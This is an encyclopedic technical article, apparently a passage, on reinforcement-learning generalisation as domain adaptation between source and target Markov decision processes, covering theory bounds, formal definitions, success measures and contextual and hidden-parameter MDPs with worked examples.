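# Generalisation in reinforcement learning as domain adaptation between a source and a target Markov decision process

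## Background: decision processes, policies and domain adaptation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Generalisation concerns how well the learned behaviour holds up when conditions differ from those of training, as when engineers train a robot's controller in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. One way to make this precise is to use domain adaptation, the part of supervised learning that deals with training on data from one distribution and predicting on another. The agent learns in one decision process (a mathematical model of decision-making), called the source, and its score is the reward it earns in a similar one, called the target.

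### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice, usually written as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), as in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

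The same chapter gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. With invented numbers filled in, the process fits in a table.

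| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a policy's value function V(s) is its expected return from state s. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. Discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

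Values satisfy the recursive Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, the policy "search when high, recharge when low" has V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)] and V(low) = 0.9 V(high), which gives V(high) ≈ 16.9. This policy is optimal here. From the same start, a robot that always searches gets 14.4, and one that always waits gets 10. If a better battery raises the chance of surviving a search on low charge from 0.6 to 0.9, T changes but the actions and the reward for each outcome do not. The value of always searching then rises to 17.6, and it becomes the optimal policy.

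### States and observations

The definition assumes that the agent knows the state, but often it does not. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is ahead. A picture of a door could come from many places in the maze, each requiring a different move. The picture is the observation, and the agent's position is the state (or part of it).

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observations, so in general it has to choose each action based on the history of its observations and actions.

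Distinguishing the two matters for generalisation because either can change without the other. For example, repainting the walls of the maze changes every picture but not the route to the exit. A policy that maps pictures to moves may still fail.

### Testing in the training environment

In supervised learning, researchers fit a predictor to one set of labelled examples and measure its error on a held-out set. This reveals whether the predictor has merely memorised its training examples. Reinforcement learning researchers long lacked a similar practice. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that much research relied on benchmarks such as the Atari video games and the MuJoCo physics simulator, where agents were tested in exactly the same environment they were trained in.

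In a large MDP, the agent will reach states it never visited in training and must act sensibly there. Murphy distinguishes this generalisation across states within one MDP from generalisation across MDPs. Testing an agent in its training environment can measure the first, though it does not always do so, and it cannot measure the second.

The Brute is an algorithm that exploits the determinism of the original Atari test suite, in which every game began in the same state and the same sequence of button presses always had the same result. It records the sequences it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally presses a random button in search of a better one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image. The Brute averaged 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501 in Asterix and 1,432 to 673 in Space Invaders, but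 scored far below DQN in the other three games. The paper then introduced "sticky actions", where at each step, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignored the agent's choice and repeated the previous action. The Brute's average fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN scored 3,123 and 687.

That second run showed that the deterministic score could not be used to tell a memorised script from a policy that responds to events. It did not test transfer, because its agents also trained with sticky actions. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reproduces, is closer to a transfer test. A memorising network did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness, while a network trained with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games but held up better outside them. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework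 for Atari research, has since made sticky actions the default.

Testing an agent on conditions withheld from training can reveal overfitting, but it is not obvious which conditions to withhold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent can overfit to a map layout, a traffic pattern or a simulator bug, and fresh random seeds will not expose this if every seed shares the same bug. For network control, the textbook recommends withholding whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of heavy load. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a random split of recorded robot episodes may leave the same objects and rooms in both the training and test sets, whereas CALVIN, a benchmark for robot manipulation, withholds an entire environment. Some applications have no other environment to withhold. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that someone who wants to control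 one particular physical plant does not have a collection of other plants to try the agent on first.

### Domain adaptation in supervised learning

Testing a predictor on held-out data of the same kind as its training data shows how well it will do on more data of that kind. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when the predictor is applied to a different kind of data. For example, a spam filter might be trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new user. The new user's mail has a different make-up, but people mostly agree on what spam is, so the filter should still work to some degree. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function that gives the correct label for each input. The source domain has plenty of labelled examples, while the target domain has few or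 none, though unlabelled target examples are often easy to get.

We need a measure of how far apart two distributions are to work out how large the target error can be when the source error is small. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If 30% of the old users' mail comes from mailing lists and 50% of the new user's does, the distance is at least 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

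A mistake by the filter is an event, so moving from source to target changes its probability by at most the total variation distance, as long as the correct labels stay the same. This gives a first bound on the target error. If the labels change, the bound needs another term for the average disagreement between the two labelling functions. Ben-David and colleagues use twice the total variation distance in their bound, while Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses it once.

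This bound has two weaknesses. Nobody can estimate the total variation distance reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too strict, because it takes in every conceivable event when the only events of interest are mistakes that the predictors under consideration could make. The main theorem of Ben-David and colleagues therefore uses a narrower measure. For any predictor h from a chosen class H,

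target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ.

The source error is the part that ordinary training reduces. The divergence term, ½ d, is the greatest amount by which the rate of disagreement between any two predictors in H can differ from source to target. It can be estimated without labels, and with finite samples the theorem adds a correction that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor, the member of H for which that sum is lowest.

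The target error of h is at most the target error of the best joint predictor, h*, plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ d. The disagreement rate on source inputs is in turn at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound. A filter with a source error of 5%, a divergence term of 10% and a λ of 4% will thus err on at most 19% of the new user's mail, and may well err on less.

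λ is the awkward term. Suppose the new user receives exactly the same mix of mail as everyone else but wants the newsletters, a fifth of the total, that the others regard as spam. The divergence is zero. Yet every filter gets those newsletters wrong for one side or the other, so λ is at least 0.2, and no quantity of unlabelled mail would reveal it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses the same limitation: matching the input distributions may not suffice, and measuring the last term usually takes labelled target data. The exact form of λ is partly an artefact of the proof. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that routing the argument through the true labelling functions, instead of through h*, removes it. What takes its place is the error that one domain's labelling function makes on the other domain, and in the newsletter case that is 0.2 again.

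Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by training classifiers to tell favourable Amazon product reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing as the target and other product categories as sources. To approximate the divergence, they trained a second classifier to identify which category a review came from, and took higher accuracy to mean a greater distance between categories. More distant sources did lead to higher target error. The bound's numerical value was useless for books and DVDs, because the estimated distance alone exceeded one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound was more useful for deciding how much weight to give source data. For values close to those of the experiment, the bound is lowest when the source is ignored once about 3,130 labelled target examples are available, however much source data there is.

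### What sequential choice adds

The analogy with supervised learning is limited because an agent's action influences which state comes next, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message has no influence on which message arrives next. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of its first state multiplied, at every step, by π(a|s) and T(s, a, s′), so it depends on the policy as well as the environment. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) contrast classical statistical learning, where the learner receives a dataset at the outset, with interactive problems, where the learner's own decisions shape the data it collects.

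The distance between source and target therefore depends on the policy as well as on the two environments. For example, under search-and-recharge the can-collecting robot never searches on low charge, so the difference between its old and new batteries has no effect and the value is 16.9 with both. Under constant searching, the value is 14.4 with one battery and 17.6 with the other.

Mistakes also accumulate. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a program that learns to drive laps from recordings of an expert who always keeps near the middle of the lane. One mistake takes the car off the centre line to a position that isn't in the recordings, where the program is more likely to make another and can soon lose control. The program can therefore have low error on the expert's states and still drive very poorly.

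A classifier with an error rate of 1% gets about one of 100 separate inputs wrong. If a driving policy errs with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, and its first error forfeits the reward from that step onward, the expected loss is about 37 steps' worth of reward. This is the pessimistic case, since many real errors are recoverable. How well the policy can recover depends on whether it has learned what to do off the centre line.

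The usual remedies in imitation learning give the policy a chance to learn how to recover from unfamiliar states. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger, a method that runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. A reinforcement learning agent gets comparable practice because it trains on the consequences of its own actions, but it gets that practice in the source. If the target's transitions or observations lead it into states that its policy rarely or never reached during training, it has had little or no chance to learn how to recover from them.

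## The definition: train in a source environment, evaluate in a target environment

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, carried domain adaptation over to reinforcement learning by making each domain an MDP. The source, where the agent trains, is D_S = (S_S, A_S, T_S, R_S), and the target, where it earns its score, is D_T = (S_T, A_T, T_T, R_T), with the same discount factor in both. Four conditions relate the two processes:

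- S_S ≠ S_T: the states may differ, even greatly.
- A_S = A_T: the actions are the same.
- T_S ≈ T_T: the transition probabilities are similar.
- R_S ≈ R_T: the rewards are similar.

Their example is a Jaco robot arm that has to reach for an object. The source is a MuJoCo simulation of the arm, and the target is the real arm. The agent sees only camera images, which look different in simulation than in reality, but it controls the same motors in both. The transitions are similar because the same physics applies, and the rewards are similar because both depend on how close the fingertips are to the object.

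### States that may differ

This condition makes it possible to train on easily generated simulated pictures. Higgins and colleagues call the pictures states, but in POMDP terms they are observations, and a single picture need not satisfy the Markov property. Pictures can differ between source and target because the renderer changes, as it does between the simulator and the real camera, or because the same renderer shows new combinations of things.

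Higgins and colleagues illustrate the second case with a source where oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red rooms. An agent rewarded for picking up oranges can perform perfectly there by learning that an orange in a blue room is good and an apple in a red room is bad. If the target swaps the rooms, that rule covers neither combination, although the agent should still pick up oranges.

Taken literally, the condition on states makes the condition on transitions hard to satisfy. If the states are pictures, T_S gives the probabilities of the next rendered picture and T_T those of the next real picture. When no rendered picture exactly matches a real one, the total variation distance between these distributions is 1, the maximum, however similar the arms are. The transitions therefore have to be similar in terms of the underlying states, such as the joint angles and the position of the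 object.

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, keep the four conditions and make this point explicit. In their example, a car learns to drive in sunshine and must then drive in rain. They divide the features of a picture into domain-specific ones, such as the weather, and domain-general ones, such as the car's motion, and assume that transitions and rewards depend only on the general ones. T and R are then equal across the domains over the general features, although they differ over raw pictures. This replaces "≈" with "=", but it assumes that such a division exists and that a neural network can find it. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that only the observations differ between domains. Adaptation then means learning which source state each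 target picture corresponds to and passing that state to the source policy.

### Shared actions

If the actions are the same in both environments, the agent can execute the policy's outputs in the target without translation. *Reward as Observation* (2026) is an extreme example, with a policy whose only inputs are its most recent rewards and actions. These have the same form in both environments, so the policy can run in the target even if the two environments' observations have nothing in common. However, the policy needs frequent, informative rewards, and it must receive them in the target while it runs.

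If the source and target don't share actions, there may be no policy to transfer. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) uses the same notation but lets both states and actions differ completely, for example between an arm with three links and one with four. Gupta, Devin and colleagues call direct transfer of a policy "typically impossible" between very different bodies. Instead, they use a skill that both robots already have to learn two functions, f and g, which map the states of each robot into a common feature space. The second robot then learns the new skill by reinforcement learning, with extra guidance to match the first robot's features. They assume that f and g can make the states visited by the two optimal policies look alike. As they point out, this is trivially true if f and g map every state to zero,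 so the assumption is meaningful only to the extent that the functions preserve information.

Joshi and Chowdhary (2018), in *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice*, study a case in between. Their source task is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left, right or not at all, and their target task is to balance a bicycle by turning the handlebars left, right or not at all. Both tasks have three actions, but the actions differ in meaning and strength. The method therefore needs a mapping between the two sets of states and a correction to the source policy based on a model of the bicycle. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026) covers the general case, where states, actions, transitions and rewards may all differ, and describes learned mappings between domains as a common component of such methods.

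The same action can have different effects in the source and target environments. Each of the nine joints of the Jaco arm had 11 possible speed commands in both environments, but Higgins and colleagues reduced the speeds on the real arm for safety. The environments therefore differed in T rather than A, though the researchers found no significant loss of performance from this difference.

An action may also stop being available. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, attach a mask to an MDP that marks each action in each state as valid or invalid. An invalid action leads to a dead end with no further reward. In one motivating case, each action refines an engineering design, and checking whether the result meets the project's constraints can take extensive simulation. In their transfer experiments, source and target share the underlying MDP but have different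 masks. The set of actions is the same in both, but where the target's mask blocks an action that was valid in the source, the total variation distance between that action's source and target outcome distributions is 1, because it always leads to the dead end in the target and never does in the source.

Requiring shared actions therefore does limit the definition, and keeping the invalid actions on the list only shifts the problem to the condition T_S ≈ T_T. Reboul and colleagues also calculate how much reward is lost while learning a mask by trial and error. Suppose validity depends on d features of the state and action, and episodes last H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. In the worst case, any learner loses at least (H/4) × min(K, d − 1) in expected reward over K episodes, compared with one that knows the mask. With 10 steps and 16 features, the loss is at least 37.5 after 15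 episodes, while a perfect episode earns at most 10. In their experiments, knowing that the target's mask was close to the source's reduced the loss, and it helped more when the masks were closer.

### Similar transitions and rewards

If the source and target transitions were unrelated, practice in the source would teach the agent nothing about what its actions do in the target. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where only the transitions differ, while the states, actions, rewards and distribution of starting states stay the same. For instance, a fast, aggressive driving style that suits a dry track can end in a crash on ice. Many later papers use this narrower definition, including *DADiff* (2026) and *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

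Eysenbach and colleagues replace "≈" with the assumption that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. Otherwise, the best behaviour in the target might rely on a transition the agent could never have practised. The reverse need not hold, because an agent can learn to avoid a shortcut that exists only in the source. The condition ignores how likely each transition is, so the probabilities can differ greatly between source and target. But it is extremely strict in a deterministic simulator, where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome and any change to that outcome violates the condition.

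Similar rewards ensure that behaviour worth learning in the source is still worthwhile in the target. If the reward changes and the agent has no way to detect this, it will keep competently pursuing the old goal. This resembles the spam example, where the same newsletters arrived but their correct label was different. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary between environments, the policy often needs some indication of the current goal, because without one no single policy can succeed in all of them.

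The two similarity conditions are also not entirely separate. *RIFT* (2026) points out that the same rule for scoring transitions can give different expected rewards when the dynamics change. For example, when the can-collecting robot searches on low charge, its expected reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 with the old battery and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 with the new one. The new battery therefore changes only the transitions if rewards are written as R(s, a, s′), but it changes both the transitions and the rewards if they are written as expected rewards r(s, a).

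The main variants compare as follows.

| Work | States | Actions | Transitions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | may differ | same | similar | similar |
| Xing and colleagues | pictures differ | same | same over general features | same over general features |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | same | same | differ | same |
| Gupta and colleagues | may differ | may differ | differ | similar |
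| Reboul and colleagues | same | same list, different valid ones | same for valid actions | same for valid actions |

### Access to the target

The definition specifies where the agent trains and where it is evaluated, but not what information about the target the learner may use before evaluation. Papers differ widely on this, and a method's results with target data are weak evidence of how it would perform without any.

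At the strictest level, the learner gets nothing from the target. Higgins and colleagues worked in this setting, although they still used some knowledge of the target to design the source. They placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one was. In their video game experiments, the target was a pink room containing hats and cans, a pairing the agent had never seen in that room, but its vision system had already trained on pictures showing every type of object in every room.

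At the next level, the learner gets unlabelled observations from the target. Xing and colleagues trained a vision system on 100,000 pictures from each of five versions of a car-racing game, the source and four targets. They then trained the driving policy in the source alone, and kept two further versions hidden throughout as a stricter test. A learner can tell from pictures that the grass is a different colour in the target, but not that the rewards are different, and it can learn little from a random collection of still pictures about whether the brakes are weaker.

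A fixed dataset of target experience also records actions, next states and rewards, so it contains evidence about dynamics and goals, but only for the situations that came up during recording. *RIFT* and *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation* both use such a dataset, with far less data from the target than from the source. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for changes in dynamics, limits the target dataset to 5,000 transitions for walking robots and robot hands and 10,000 for mazes. It keeps the dataset small because existing methods can learn a good policy from a large target dataset alone, which would make the source unnecessary.

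With limited interaction, the agent can act in the target a few times and so test the transitions it is unsure about. Eysenbach and colleagues allow this, as does *DADiff*. The ranking is by kind of information, not amount, so a large dataset can be more useful than a few trials. If interaction is unlimited, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning in the target, and the source can at most save time.

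### Conflicting names

The term "domain adaptation" has no settled meaning in this literature. Higgins and colleagues use "zero-shot domain adaptation" to mean evaluating a policy in the target without retraining it. Eysenbach and colleagues define "domain adaptation for RL" as using source experience together with a small number of interactions in the target. Kirk and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use target data, so they exclude these methods from their survey of zero-shot generalisation. They call the problem they survey "zero-shot policy transfer", a name they take partly from Higgins and colleagues. Under their definitions, the work of Higgins and colleagues is zero-shot policy transfer rather than domain adaptation.

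Under Kirk and colleagues' definition of "zero-shot", a policy with a memory may still adapt within a single episode, but it is not allowed to carry what it has learned into later episodes. For example, it may drive more gently once the car has started to slide.

The term "cross-domain" is no clearer. *DADP* (2026) uses it to mean that only the transitions differ, and explicitly warns that it does not mean "cross-task". Joshi and Chowdhary use it for transfer from a cart to a bicycle.

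### Three measures of success

Suppose an agent can take a bridge, take a detour or stay where it is. The bridge leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 in the source but only 0.5 in the target, and to nothing if the crossing fails. The detour yields 7 for certain in both, and staying put yields 0. Writing J_S(π) and J_T(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the source and the target, there are three quantities to keep apart:

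- The target return is J_T(π).
- The generalisation gap is J_S(π) − J_T(π).
- The target regret is the highest return that any policy could achieve in the target, minus J_T(π).

| Policy | Source return | Target return | Generalisation gap | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

An agent that trains perfectly in the source will choose the bridge. It loses 4.5 when it moves to the target, but better generalisation could recover only 2 of that, because the detour is the best policy available there. Staying put has a gap of 0 but is the worst policy available. Kirk and colleagues make the same criticism of the gap, noting that a random policy is likely to have a gap of 0.

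The problem also arises in practice. Xing and colleagues trained agents to drive in a simulated evening and tested them at noon and in heavy rain. One agent used CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one visual style to another. It scored 334 both in the evening and at noon, so it had almost no gap. Another agent, which worked from a compressed version of each picture, scored 1,114 in the evening and 674 at noon. Its gap was 440, but it still scored about twice as much at noon as the CycleGAN agent. The gap can also be negative. The agent that Xing and colleagues trained with their own method scored 1,125 in the evening and 1,176 at noon.

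Target regret avoids these difficulties, but it requires knowing the best achievable return in the target, which is rarely possible outside toy examples. The return of any good policy is a lower bound on the best return. Since one agent earned 1,176 at noon, the regret of the other two was at least 842 and 502. Lyu and colleagues use an expert policy in place of the best one and ignore performance in the source. Their score is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 100 for the expert. In the bridge example, choosing at random among the three options earns 4 in the target and an expert earns 7, so the bridge scores 33, the detour 100 and staying put −133.

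Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by target return, with the gap as an additional measure. They see a use for the gap when the benchmark is very unlike the eventual application. A user might then prefer a method with a smaller gap to one with a higher test score, because the method with the smaller gap is less likely to perform unexpectedly after deployment.

### How similar is similar enough

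Neither Higgins and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues attach a measure to "≈" in their definitions, so we cannot check whether a given source and target qualify. A simple threshold on the transition probabilities would not be enough, because the effect of a change in the dynamics also depends on the agent's alternatives. In the bridge example, a bridge that holds with probability p in the target is worth 10p, which beats the detour whenever p is above 0.7. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 opens a gap of 2 but causes no regret, because the bridge is still the best choice. A fall to 0.5 causes a regret of 2, but it would cause none if the detour were worth only 4.

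Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, propose a distance between states in different MDPs that accounts for all available actions. For every pair of actions, one from each state, they compute a mismatch equal to the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the distance between the distributions of next states. They then match each action with its closest counterpart in the other MDP, and the distance between the two states is the largest mismatch among these matches. Because the distance between distributions depends on the distances between individual states, the calculation starts with all state distances at zero and repeats until they converge.

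The bridge example involves a single decision, so the distance depends only on expected rewards. The bridge's expected reward is 9.5 in the source and 5 in the target, while the detour's is 7 and the third action's is 0 in both. The source's bridge is closest to the target's detour, with a mismatch of 2.5, and the target's bridge is closest to the source's detour, with a mismatch of 2. The other actions match exactly. The distance is the larger mismatch, 2.5, which equals the difference between the best achievable returns, 9.5 and 7. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is never smaller than that difference.

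When the distance is small, similar returns are available in both MDPs, but different actions may be needed to achieve them. An agent that keeps its source policy will still choose the bridge in the target. Tao and colleagues' guarantee for a transferred policy therefore includes a second term, the largest mismatch between an action and the one that replaces it in the target, which is 4.5 for the bridge. With no later rewards (γ = 0), their theorem limits the regret to 2.5 + 4.5 = 7. This bound is correct but uninformative, since the actual regret is 2 and no policy in the example can have a regret above 7. Calculating the distance also requires the target's rewards and transition probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them, and a zero-shot learner has neither.

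## Formalisations that use a whole family of environments

A policy that does well in one target may just happen to suit that target. Almost all the benchmarks that Kirk and colleagues surveyed use a family of environments, where the agent trains in some members and is tested in others. Formal definitions of such families differ in what may change from one member to the next and in how much the agent learns about the change.

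### Contextual MDPs

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind a website that chooses content for many kinds of visitors. A visitor's response depends on age, device, location and other characteristics that stay constant throughout the visit. Hallak and colleagues call these characteristics the context. Their contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts and M maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. All contexts share the states S and actions A. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) uses a similar definition.

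The context could instead be part of the state. Hallak and colleagues object that this would split the state space into pieces with no transitions between them, since a visitor's age doesn't change during a visit. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless include the context in the state, following Ghosh and colleagues (2021). In their version the state is a pair (s, c), and the probability of moving to (s′, c′) is zero unless c′ = c. They also add a distribution p(c), from which the environment draws a context at the start of each episode, and an observation function that can show the agent the context or hide it. If the context is hidden, the whole family is one large POMDP.

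Procgen, a set of video games built for research on generalisation, is a typical example of a family of environments. Each game is a contextual MDP whose context is the random seed that a program uses to generate the level. In medicine, the context could be the patient, because the effects of a treatment and the results of tests depend on who the patient is.

Whether a problem involves one environment or many is partly a matter of convention. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that an MDP with a random starting state can also be described as a population of deterministic MDPs, one for each random seed. An agent that fails on new seeds has then failed to generalise across MDPs, rather than within a single MDP as in the usual description. Kirk and colleagues do not count the random seed of a stochastic environment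 as a context, because nobody can choose the seed in the real world.

### Zero-shot policy transfer

To turn a contextual MDP into a test of generalisation, Kirk and colleagues choose a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps or episodes and produces a single policy π. The aim is to maximise

J(π) = Σ p_test(c) J_c(π),

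where the sum runs over the test contexts, J_c(π) is the expected return in context c, and p_test is the context distribution restricted to the test set and rescaled to add up to 1. This is their formal definition of zero-shot policy transfer. In Procgen's standard version, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and its score is its average return over the full distribution of levels.

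Policies with the same average score can perform very differently across test contexts. A policy that earns 10 in half the contexts and nothing in the rest averages 5, as does one that earns 5 in every context. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting results on several test sets, each testing a different kind of generalisation. Other definitions use the worst case instead of the average.

### A source and a target as two contexts

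A source and a target form a contextual MDP with two contexts, one for training and one for testing. J(π) averages over test contexts, so with only one it equals the target return. In the bridge example, the context sets the probability that the bridge holds, 0.95 or 0.5, and the target returns are still 5 for the bridge and 7 for the detour.

This translation drops the requirement that the two environments be similar. The contextual MDP requires shared actions, but M can assign unrelated transitions and rewards to the two contexts. Kirk and colleagues accept this in order to cover every case, and note that one could easily design contextual MDPs in which generalising to new contexts is impossible. The "≈" used by Higgins and colleagues is vague, but it does exclude such cases.

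Hallak and colleagues call one MDP an ε-approximation of another if, for every state and action, the absolute differences between their probabilities of each next state sum to at most ε. This sum is twice the total variation distance. For the bridge it is |0.95 − 0.5| + |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.9, out of a possible 2. They use this definition to describe errors in a model that the agent estimates from data, and don't require the contexts themselves to be close. Malik, Li and Ravikumar, in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, do include closeness in the problem definition, as a condition they call Weak Proximity.

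The translation lets researchers describe how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. The two sets may come from the same distribution, as in Procgen, or from different ones, as when an agent trains in simulation and runs on a real robot. If contexts are numbers, such as values for friction and gravity, researchers can also say where a test context lies relative to the training range.

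In Kirk and colleagues' example, the agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies within the training range. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues call a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together. They also define this case as lying in the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest convex region that contains them, but their example falls outside it. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) add in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a test can interpolate along one dimension while extrapolating along another.

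An agent trained in a single source context has no range of values to interpolate within, so it must extrapolate to any target with a different friction or gravity. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to do this correctly. They find that benchmarks with one training context and many test contexts mostly vary appearance.

Besides distance along an axis, it is useful to distinguish contexts by whether the agent could have reached the test's starting state during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) make this distinction in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, for contexts that differ only in their starting state. If the test's starting state was reachable, every state the agent meets in the test was also reachable in training, because no action leads out of the reachable set. A policy that is optimal in all reachable states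 is therefore optimal in the test. In *Explore-Go* (2024), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues acknowledge that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this, since a policy that had memorised every reachable state would also succeed. The guarantee does not hold if the test has a background colour that no action could have produced in training.

### How the two definitions relate

In Kirk and colleagues' view, Higgins and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues (2017) studied particular problems within this class and concentrated on methods for their own experiments, without formalising the class as a whole. This is a fair description of scope, but the source and target definition also includes similarity conditions that the general class lacks, so restricting the general definition to fewer contexts does not reproduce it.

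They also warn against testing on a single context. A method developed against one target may overfit to it and fail on similar targets. This matters most for research on general methods, and less for an engineer with a single plant to control. But if the engineer tries 50 methods on the plant and keeps the best, information from the target has influenced the choice of policy, and the best score will tend to overstate how well that policy performs.

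Researchers define "domain generalisation" in different ways. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) distinguish it from domain adaptation because the learner has no target data and the model is not updated after training. In reinforcement learning, they take a domain to be an environment in which the agent solves the same task, with the same reward function, under different dynamics or observations. The agent may not make any trials in the target, even unrewarded ones. By this definition, the "zero-shot domain adaptation" of Higgins and colleagues is closer to domain generalisation. Kirk and colleagues use the term for cases where the training and test environments come from different distributions, so in their usage the standard Procgen test is zero-shot but is not domain generalisation.

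One practical advantage of having several source domains rather than one is that a method can set some aside as practice targets. Li and colleagues' method does this at each training step, and favours policy changes that improve performance on both the set-aside domains and the rest.

### Hidden-parameter MDPs

The general contextual MDP does not specify how its members are related, but several narrower families do. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) starts with the example of an agent that has swung several baseball bats and picks up a new one. The new bat differs in weight and length, but the physics of swinging is the same.

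In their model, the transition probabilities are T(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ is a short list of numbers, such as the bat's length and weight. The environment draws θ from a distribution at the start of each task and keeps it constant until the next. The agent knows when it has a new bat but does not observe θ. The reward function is the same for every θ. The model makes T_S ≈ T_T precise by having source and target share one transition function and differ only in the values of a few parameters.

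Environments that differ in only a few parameters can still need different policies. When Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole balanced on a cart, the optimal policy was still to push the cart left if the pole fell to the left. When they varied the masses of an acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent swings upright by applying torque at the middle joint, a policy learned with one pair of masses generally did poorly with another. Their agent had to estimate the parameters from experience in the new task, and it came close to optimal performance within 5 episodes, compared with 15 for an agent that started from an average of all the training tasks. This is fast adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer, because the agent learns across several episodes in the target.

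The term "hidden-parameter MDP" has since broadened. Kirk and colleagues describe a generalised version by Perez and colleagues (2020) in which the hidden parameters also affect rewards. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a two-player model in which the hidden parameter affects both transitions and rewards and may change during an episode. A result for hidden-parameter MDPs in one paper may therefore depend on assumptions that another paper using the same term does not make.

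### Block MDPs

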